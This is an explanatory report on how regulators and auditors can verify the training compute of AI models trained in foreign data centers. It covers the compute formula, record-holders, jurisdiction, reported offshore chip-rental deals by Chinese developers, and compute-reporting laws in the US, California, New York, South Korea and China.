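# Training AI models in foreign data centers: how outside verifiers can check the compute used

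## How training compute is checked, and what changes when training moves abroad

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers train each of their largest models on thousands of specialized chips that work together in a data center for weeks or months, performing more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

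Regulators use training compute as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is attractive as a measure partly because a large training run needs physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect than a dataset or an algorithm (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But when Ansari surveyed the EU, US and UK arrangements in April 2026, all of them relied on compute figures reported by developers, and none had an independent technical way to check those figures.

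A verifier is anyone who checks the developer's figure for training compute, such as a regulator, an appointed expert or an outside auditor. Verifiers need records from the data center. If the data center is in their own country, they can usually get these records through a legal order or a visit. But developers increasingly train models in other countries, where verifiers have no legal authority over the machines, the meters or the people who run them.

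### The formula

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, meaning broadly capable models that can perform many distinct tasks. The guidelines do not bind anyone, but they give developers a hardware-based method for estimating training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

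Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, in FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes the same formula for audits of cloud companies, so disagreements will not come from the arithmetic.

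Take a developer with its headquarters in country A. It rents 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, in a data center in country B. The cloud company that rents them out comes from country C. Training lasts 90 days, and the developer then sells the model in the EU. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Assume 40% utilization (the Commission's own worked examples assume 50%). Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

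20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The cloud company would bill this run in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour, so 20,000 chips for 90 days comes to 20,000 × 24 × 90, or 43.2 million GPU-hours. The run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its fifteenth day.

Some of these inputs are more certain than others. Anyone with access can count chips and days. Peak speed is on the data sheet, but it depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the A100, an older Nvidia chip, at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a verifier who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. Utilization is the least certain input because it varies from run to run and no data sheet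 lists it, so a bill alone yields only a range of compute figures.

A verifier can also estimate total training compute without hardware data. For many large language models, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (the chunks of text it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20.5 trillion tokens needs about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the example. If the two estimates agree, that is decent evidence for the figure, provided that their inputs come from different sources, since a developer who supplies both sets of inputs can make the estimates match.

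Both sides also have to count the same operations before they compare totals. For models that may cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission wants the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. Safety evaluations, failed experiments and recomputation do not count. In recomputation, chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, which can add many operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a developer who honestly reports a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Counters on the chips register the repeated work too, so a verifier has to ask what a developer's utilization figure includes.

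The Commission also accepts an error margin of 30% around the reported estimate, which in the example is a range of about 4.3 to 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This is generous, but developers sometimes have to estimate before training has finished.

### Who holds the records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, is still the best general account of what a cloud company knows about its customers. Combined with the audit steps in Avellar and Grunewald, it provides enough detail for a fairly concrete list for the running example. For the locations below, we assume the usual arrangement, in which each company keeps its business papers at headquarters and its machine records near the machines.

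| Record | What it helps to establish | Who holds it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Model size, tokens processed, speed, interruptions | Developer | A, perhaps with copies on rented storage in B |
| Scheduler and allocation records | Which chips ran which job, and when | Cloud company, or the developer if it runs its own scheduler | B, perhaps with copies in C or A |
| Contract and invoices | GPU-hours bought | Cloud company and developer | C and A |
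| Chip inventories, serial numbers, customs papers | Number and type of chips | Data center operator, exporter, customs authorities | B and the exporting country |
| Electricity meters | Energy used by the whole site | Data center operator and power company | B |
| Network records | Whether the chips worked as one cluster | Cloud company | B |
| Chip telemetry (automatic activity records) | Utilization | Cloud company, if it collects them | B |

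A scheduler is the software that assigns chips to jobs. Its records matter because they connect an invoice to a particular piece of work.

Nearly everything physical is in country B. The records most likely to exist elsewhere are the training logs and invoices, which come from the two companies with a financial stake in the deal. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes services that large cloud vendors sell to keep both processing and audit logs in one jurisdiction. These services are for running finished models rather than training them, but customers who train models also want their data to stay in one place.

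Some records are also easier for a customer to falsify than others. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers can fake much of their identity information but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the provider's billing data. Power and network readings fall in between, because a customer could disguise its workload, but doing so would probably make it run slower. All of this assumes the cloud provider is honest, since a provider that wants to help its customer can edit its own invoices.

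Even an honest provider can verify only part of a developer's claim, because by design it normally cannot inspect or keep the customer's code and data. The cloud company in the example could confirm 43.2 million GPU-hours and a steady, heavy power draw, but not that those hours were used to train the model now on sale in Europe. Only the training logs link the hours to that model, and the developer holds them.

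### Home, host, market and supplier states

Four kinds of state have some claim on a training run abroad.

The home state is where the developer has its headquarters, country A in the example. International law lets a state regulate its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Country A can order the developer to report its compute and hand over its logs. It can also search the developer's offices and question staff who live in country A. It has no such authority over the power company in country B.

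The host state, B, is in the opposite position. Its officials can enter the data center, read the meters and match serial numbers against the inventory. But B may have no rule on training compute and little reason to write one, since the data center brings in investment and most of the model's users may live elsewhere.

The market state is where the developer sells the model. In the example this is the EU, which acts as one market. It can set conditions for selling there, called market-access rules, wherever the model was trained. Because the developer wants European customers, the EU has a good deal of leverage over it, but much less over a cloud company that does no business in Europe.

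The supplier state is the country whose export law covers the chips, which for the H100 is the United States. US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country, and foreign resellers are liable under it too. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, could use license conditions on exported chips to restrict who rents them remotely, though it has not yet used that authority. Tan also expects host countries to object to American rules over infrastructure on their soil. Legal authority also has practical limits. Avellar and Grunewald write that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to foreign company records and possibly on-site inspections.

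Country C, the cloud company's home country, does not fit any of the four roles, but it can matter as much as any of them. *Beyond Training* cites a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three levels of control over compute: the territory where the data center stands, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. Country C has control at the second level, so it can order its cloud company to produce invoices and allocation records from a subsidiary in B.

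For a large part of the world's AI capacity outside the US, the operator's home country (country C) is the United States, which also supplies most of the advanced chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the US. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% when weighted by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. These numbers are rough because they come from public sources up to 2024, include planned projects, and leave 36% of the total value with no identified operator.

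One government can hold several of these positions at once. If an American developer rents American chips from an American cloud company in a foreign data center, the US government is the home state, the supplier state and country C, and only the building is outside its territory. The running example is harder because the positions belong to different governments, and none of them can assemble the full file alone.

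### Making rules and enforcing them

International law has accepted for a century that a state may regulate conduct it cannot reach. The classic source is a case that began with a collision on the high seas in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him for manslaughter. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct aboard a French ship in international waters.

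The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and courts to events abroad. Turkey could try Demons because he was in Turkey. If the *Lotus* had sailed home to France instead, Turkish law could still have covered him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

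Lawyers today draw slightly finer distinctions. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) discusses an influential American summary of the law that separates the power to make law, the power to apply it through courts and the power to compel compliance, each with different limits. States also have less freedom to make law than the *Lotus* judgment suggests, because the summary requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. Nationality and territory usually qualify, but Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is strong enough, and asks whether a foreign payment has a genuine connection to the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank.

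The home state's claim to jurisdiction over training compute appears to meet this test. So does the market state's, because the developer has chosen to sell there and because states also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has substantial effects on their territory. The supplier state's claim is easier to dispute when its only link to the training is an American chip in someone else's data center.

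A regulator's legal power to require compute reports can extend much further than its ability to check them. The EU can require the developer to report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, fine the developer, and keep the model off the European market, but it cannot send an inspector into the data center in country B unless B agrees.

Richardson and colleagues likewise argue that several governments can claim jurisdiction over one data center of any kind, and that whether a claim gives a government control depends on its enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and existing agreements between states.

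A regulator can partly get around this by ordering the developer to bring the records out of country B and penalizing it at home if it refuses. This works when the developer has the records or a contractual right to them, and when country B has no blocking statute, a law that forbids handing records to foreign authorities without local permission. It does not work on a power company over which the regulator has no authority.

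### Three ways a check can fail

A compute figure can go unchecked because of three separate failures, which have different remedies, though people tend to describe them all as a problem of "visibility". For example, an inspection treaty does not help if the developer never had to report anything, and a new reporting law does not give verifiers access to a data center they are barred from entering.

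Sometimes a developer has no duty to report its training compute, so a run can go unreported without any deception. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the White House revoked it in January 2025. The running example, at 6.2 × 10^25 operations, would have been below that threshold anyway. Market-access rules also leave a gap, because the EU's rule may never apply to a developer that doesn't sell in the EU or that uses its model only internally.

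In other cases the duty exists, but the verifier cannot get at the records, which is the problem that moving abroad causes most directly. The EU receives a figure, but the allocation logs and meter readings needed to check it are in country B. If the same run had taken place in a data center inside the EU, with the same chips and the same cloud company, the regulator could have inspected these records on site. More technology does not necessarily help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers network taps, power sensors and staff interviews as evidence of how chips have been used. The taps and sensors would have to go inside the data center, and most of the staff who know the machines live nearby, so country B's consent matters here too.

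The third failure is that verifiers get access to records they can't trust, most obviously because the records are forged. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The defendants allegedly thought they could fool even an on-site visit, which verifiers of foreign training runs mostly cannot get.

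Genuine records can also mislead. Even if an electricity meter is outside the operator's control, the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of computing, because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator chooses. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on A100 chips and concluded that power readings alone constrain hidden compute only weakly against an operator who is trying to cheat. The constraint is much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much energy it should have used, but this requires the developer's code and data as well as comparable hardware.

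Accurate records can also be incomplete. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that declared computing happened as claimed from ruling out undeclared computing. Perfect records from country B would confirm the declared computing on those 20,000 chips, but they would not show a further month of training that the developer bought from another provider in a fourth country. The EU counts cumulative compute, so that month belongs in the total. Each provider's records cover only its own customers and machines, so the verifier would have to know where else to look.

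## Where developers train abroad and how the deals are arranged

Most public information about training abroad concerns Chinese developers that rent American chips in Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. The United States bars Nvidia from selling Chinese companies its Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300), the generation after the H100, so journalists have had good reason to track where those chips go. As a result, the public record probably overrepresents Chinese developers. The evidence is also weaker than the headlines suggest, because most cases rest on unnamed sources in a single newspaper story that other outlets repeated.

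### The reported cases

Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers in 2025. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. Neither company commented. The story, which The Irish Times republished as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, gives no chip counts, sites or dates for any particular run, so a verifier could not use it to fill in any term of the compute formula.

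*ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance is working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, which could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani told the newspaper that it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, or roughly 4% of that amount.

The best-documented deal is much smaller. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rents Blackwell chips in Jakarta from the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* draws on the Wall Street Journal's account of the supply chain. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in California. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the servers. Indosat then paid about $100 million for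 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in all, and had them in place by October 2025. INF Tech said it complies with US export controls and does no military research. Indosat's chief executive said only that all foreign customers are subject to the same regulation.

Tan considers a cluster of this size big enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That may be right for the largest models, but the cluster could still pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia rates each of these chips at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the running example's 40% utilization, 2,304 of them would pass the threshold after 50 days and perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP over the example's 90 days. A verifier who looks only for giant campuses would therefore miss a training run that exceeds the threshold on a cluster of this size.

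Tencent's deal is larger and consists of two contracts with Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) describes a $406 million contract for a site in Osaka with 5,000 B200 chips and an $800 million contract for a site in Sydney, starting with 10,000 of the newer B300s. People often misdescribe the deal as 15,000 B200s in Japan. Unnamed sources identified Tencent as the customer, both in the Financial Times and in a Barron's report described by Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection cites confidentiality and refers to a "major customer". Tencent did not deny the deal but said that its use of cloud services is transparent and legal.

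Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may not be independent of its main customer. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation, which reported that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and that Alibaba was both its main customer and its financial backer. That backing makes Megaspeed's invoices weaker evidence. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, but that link does not by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

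### The allegation about Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot, a Beijing developer, of breaking US export controls. The week before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

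That is weaker than the headline. The quoted statement about the chips includes the word "likely" and refers only to "its AI models", with no number of chips, site or dates. Kratsios named K3 in a separate accusation, that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training K3 on Fable's outputs. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence for that accusation either.

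Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied in general terms, crediting China's AI progress to self-reliance and openness and objecting to politicizing trade and technology. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing carried by 华尔街见闻, quotes his reply and discusses the rising risks of using Southeast Asian computing power. In the quoted remarks, Lin neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand.

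Whether Moonshot broke the law depends heavily on whether it "acquired" the chips or "accessed" them. If a Thai company had lawfully bought the GB300s and Moonshot rented time on them, US rules at the time generally allowed it. But the US banned sales of Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies, and a memo had reaffirmed that ban in May 2026. According to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, US authorities that month accused a Bangkok firm of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

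### Who owns the building, the chips and the contract

People call all of these deals "renting compute", but there are three common arrangements, and they leave a verifier with quite different records.

| | Rented cloud | Whole-cluster lease | Own machines in a rented building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer or an affiliate |
| Who assigns chips to jobs | Cloud company | Often the developer | Developer |
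| What the developer pays for | GPU-hours | Every chip in the cluster, for years | Space, power and cooling |
| What the other party can normally record | Chips and hours for each job | Total power, network traffic, hardware faults | The tenant's electricity use and who enters the building |

The industry calls this last kind of building a colocation site. Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 84% of data centers in the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia are colocation sites, whereas in the United States companies build 48% of live capacity for themselves. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* reports that ByteDance is the anchor tenant of many of the Southeast Asian sites. A cloud company can also put its own chips in a colocation site, so a verifier who has found the landlord may still not know who owns the machines.

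Chinese companies typically lease from non-Chinese owners and operators, according to the Financial Times's sources. Datasection's Sydney project involves more parties. The building belongs to DigiCo, an Australian property trust. Datasection buys the servers from Inventec, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and runs them with software it operates jointly with CUDO Ventures, a London company. Datasection's counterparty is NauNau Japan, a Tokyo intermediary, rather than Tencent or another cloud giant, and NauNau accounted for nearly all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue in the year to March 2026, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Datasection says it uses a partner to protect client data. Because of this arrangement, a verifier would not find the developer's name on the invoice.

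Datasection's contracts usually run for three years, with an optional two-year extension, and it can cancel them if US–China rules tighten. Tan reports terms of five to seven years for much of the capacity that Chinese customers have reserved in Southeast Asia. Both are far longer than a training run, so the bill is less informative about how much compute a run used. If the Osaka contract covers 5,000 chips around the clock for three years, it comes to 131.4 million GPU-hours at about $3.09 each. That is three times the 43.2 million in the running example. Tencent would owe the same amount whether it used the chips for one large training run, used them to answer users' questions or left them idle.

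Somebody on site could usually find out more about what the machines are doing. Tan writes that cloud providers are technically able to monitor workloads but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. The landlord of a colocation site can learn less because it has no access to the tenant's machines and sees little beyond the power they draw.

### How much capacity is running

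No public register lists the tenants of Southeast Asia's data centers. Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. Faisal relays a New York Times count in which at least 29 of 85 large data centers in the same four countries came from companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers. That count is second-hand and doesn't separate sites with Chinese shareholders from sites with Chinese tenants, so it doesn't show how many of the sites Chinese developers use.

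Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies rent 23% of their total computing power abroad in 2026, about two-thirds of it in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Together, the estimates imply that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of roughly 640,000 H100s abroad, enough for 32 clusters the size of the one in the running example. Because the estimates come from different authors with different methods, only the order of magnitude of this combined figure deserves much trust.

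Figures in megawatts need more care, because companies announce capacity years before they switch it on. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted capacity rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW, according to research that 华尔街见闻 cites. Contracted capacity includes unbuilt data centers, and not all of it is for AI. In Indonesia, Zankore, a venture whose backers include Indosat, aims to contract 1 GW within three years. Fortune (2026) reports that it has customers for about 200 MW, planned for the first half of 2027.

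Even claims about operating chips can be unclear. w.media reported Datasection's statement that its software was running 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand on May 18, 2026. But the same article gives July as the start date for the company's first Australian data center and lists a Bangkok cluster as a "highly probable" future project. Perhaps the software also manages other owners' chips, so a verifier would want serial numbers.

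The campuses planned in the Gulf are bigger. In May 2025 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced Stargate UAE together with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. G42 would build a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, inside a planned 5 GW campus, and the first 200 MW would open in 2026. An undated Wccftech headline described 200 MW of the campus as "coming online soon", which is still a forecast. Datasection expects to run about 10,000 B300s on 20 MW in Sydney, and at that ratio 200 MW would power about 100,000 chips. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain announced in November 2025 that it would build a 500 MW data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both projects depend on chips that the US exports under license. All of this capacity is best treated as announced rather than operating. The plans also aren't evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model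 in the Gulf, since the campuses could be used to answer users' queries instead.

### Motives, legality and the rush of November 2026

For Chinese developers, the main motive is access to chips. A data center operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that coming there was "an obvious choice" for anyone who needed the best chips. Experts cited by 华尔街见闻 say China has plenty of low- and mid-range computing power but is short of the high-end kind. Many companies train their models abroad and run them at home. DeepSeek is an exception and trains in China, on Nvidia chips it bought before the export bans took effect. Chinese companies are not allowed to send private data abroad, so when they customize a model with a local client's data, they have to do that training in China.

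Power and land matter more in the choice of host country. Singapore halted new data centers between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of both, and companies began building across the border in Malaysia (Malay Mail, 2026). Renting also lets developers avoid a large upfront payment for chips. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for the Osaka chips, while its customer spreads $406 million over three years. Less is on record about whether training abroad is cheaper overall. The Osaka figures suggest that the customer is renting to get access to the chips rather than to save money.

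Most of these arrangements were lawful when the parties made them. US export rules covered chips that crossed a border, and a customer who sent jobs over a network moved no chips. An Nvidia spokesperson told Barron's that the rules "by design" allowed approved firms to run such clouds. Tan says Chinese companies could also lawfully have rented the same chips inside the United States. 华尔街见闻 lists three exceptions: renting controlled chips without permission while under US sanctions or on the US export blacklist, hiding the customer's real owner behind a shell company, and shipping the chips on to China.

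In early November 2026, Chinese companies began to worry that this opening would close after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised the prospect of tighter US rules. Three people told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity overseas, and that other companies had contacted data center operators about reservations. Smaller labs were considering the same, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). The report mentions no signed contract. Later that month, the US announced a rule requiring data centers to have a license before they serve companies headquartered in China.

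## Reporting duties tied to the developer's nationality or to the place of training

A law that requires developers to report large training runs has to define which runs it covers, whether by the developer's nationality, the place of training, the place of sale, or the developer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group). When an American company trains at home and sells to Americans, all four criteria identify the same government. In the running example, they identify country A, country B, the EU and, if the developer belongs to a larger group, perhaps a fourth government.

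Most of the laws and proposals discussed here apply only above 10^26 FLOP, so they would not cover the running example, which uses 6.2 × 10^25. Its 20,000 chips would have to run for 147 days instead of 90 to exceed that threshold. The comparisons below therefore assume 40,000 chips running for 90 days, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The American proposal of 2024

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed how to collect these reports.

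The proposal based the duty to report on nationality. It defined a "covered U.S. person" as a US citizen or permanent resident, any individual located in the United States, or an entity "organized under the laws of the United States", including its "foreign branches". A branch is legally the same company as its head office, so an American laboratory that trained a model through a branch in Abu Dhabi would have had to report. The definition did not mention subsidiaries, which are separate companies usually formed under local law, so an American parent would have had to report only if it conducted the training run itself. Because the definition included individuals, an American engineer running a training job for an Emirati company might, on a literal reading, have had to report it.

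A report was required for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and for acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. That peak is about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a 40,000-chip cluster would not have counted. A developer also probably does not "possess" chips it rents over a network, and a foreign cloud company that owned them would not have been a US person. So for rented clusters abroad, the US government would probably have received only the report on the training run.

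The proposal's best feature for a verifier was its timing, because a verifier who hears about a run before it starts can ask the cloud company to keep its scheduler logs and meter readings. Companies had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter of anything planned for the next six months, so a notice due on April 15 covered plans up to October 15. The bureau would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The bureau's list of question topics did not include compute used in training, but the list was open-ended. The executive order also required owners of large clusters to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

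The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It had not finalized the rule when the White House revoked the order.

### California and New York

US states have since passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

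The definition does not mention geography. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) concludes that the California law may therefore apply outside the state. That is possible, but California courts normally presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to. It is easy to argue that the law covers a San Francisco laboratory that trains in Abu Dhabi, because the company is in California, but much harder to argue that it covers a Beijing laboratory with no Californian staff, customers or offices.

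New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it with nearly the same definitions as California's law but a narrower scope. It covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The scope therefore depends on both place of training and place of sale, since "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. "Developed in part" might also cover a run in Abu Dhabi if some of the engineers work in Manhattan, though nobody has yet tested that in court.

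In both states, a developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a rich parent can't avoid the extra duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the duties fall on the company that trained the model, not on its parent. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also requires a large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it if the developer or its "ultimate parent" is privately held. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

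The larger problem for checking compute is that neither California nor New York requires these reports to include the training compute, the number of chips or the country where the chips ran. When a developer releases a frontier model, California requires a public report giving the developer's website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Usually every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so they may have to report on a model they never sell. New York's requirements are very similar.

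Compute is used only to determine who has to report, and each developer calculates its own total. From the report in the example, a verifier would learn that the developer puts its total above 10^26, but not whether the figure was 1.2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26. A developer that calculates a total of 9 × 10^25 files nothing, so the state has no report to check.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

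### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4), regardless of the developer's nationality or the location of the chips. The government set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP by decree, along with other criteria. Developers of systems above the threshold that meet those criteria must manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative. This gives the ministry someone in Korea it can question and fine, though the representative is unlikely to have the training logs.

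China's main filing rule dates from August 2023 and covers generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which includes most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The rule has no compute threshold, so even the original 6.2 × 10^25 run would count if its model powered such a service. Companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public are exempt. Regulators can demand explanations of the training data and the algorithm, but the rule contains nothing about the location of the chips, so a model trained in Thailand goes through the same process as one trained in Guizhou.

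### The bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, but it has three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest public record. In the version introduced in July 2026, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a "frontier developer" and have to produce transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Higher tiers would depend on money. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts the start of the top tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending. The long title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER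 Act* (2026) refers to AI development and deployment "in interstate and foreign commerce". That phrase points to Congress's power over trade with other countries, which could support rules for foreign developers that sell to Americans. The title itself imposes no duties, however, and Trahan has since revised the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Release was also the trigger in an earlier bill from 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that bill would have banned deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce" unless developers complied with a federal evaluation program. Developers would also have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, far more than any of the state reports contain.

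The SAFE AI Act could reveal the most about training abroad. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much compute every run used, including runs abroad. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

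Whether any of these bills would cover an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia depends on how Congress finally defines a developer.

### Four training runs

Take four runs, each of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP:

- A San Francisco laboratory trains in Abu Dhabi and sells the model across the United States and in South Korea.
- A Beijing laboratory trains in Thailand and offers a chatbot only to the public in China.
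- A private Emirati laboratory trains at home and uses the model only internally.
- The Malaysian subsidiary of a Californian company trains in Malaysia, and the group uses the model only internally.

The table covers the enacted laws and the lapsed American proposal. It leaves out the bills in Congress because their coverage could still change.

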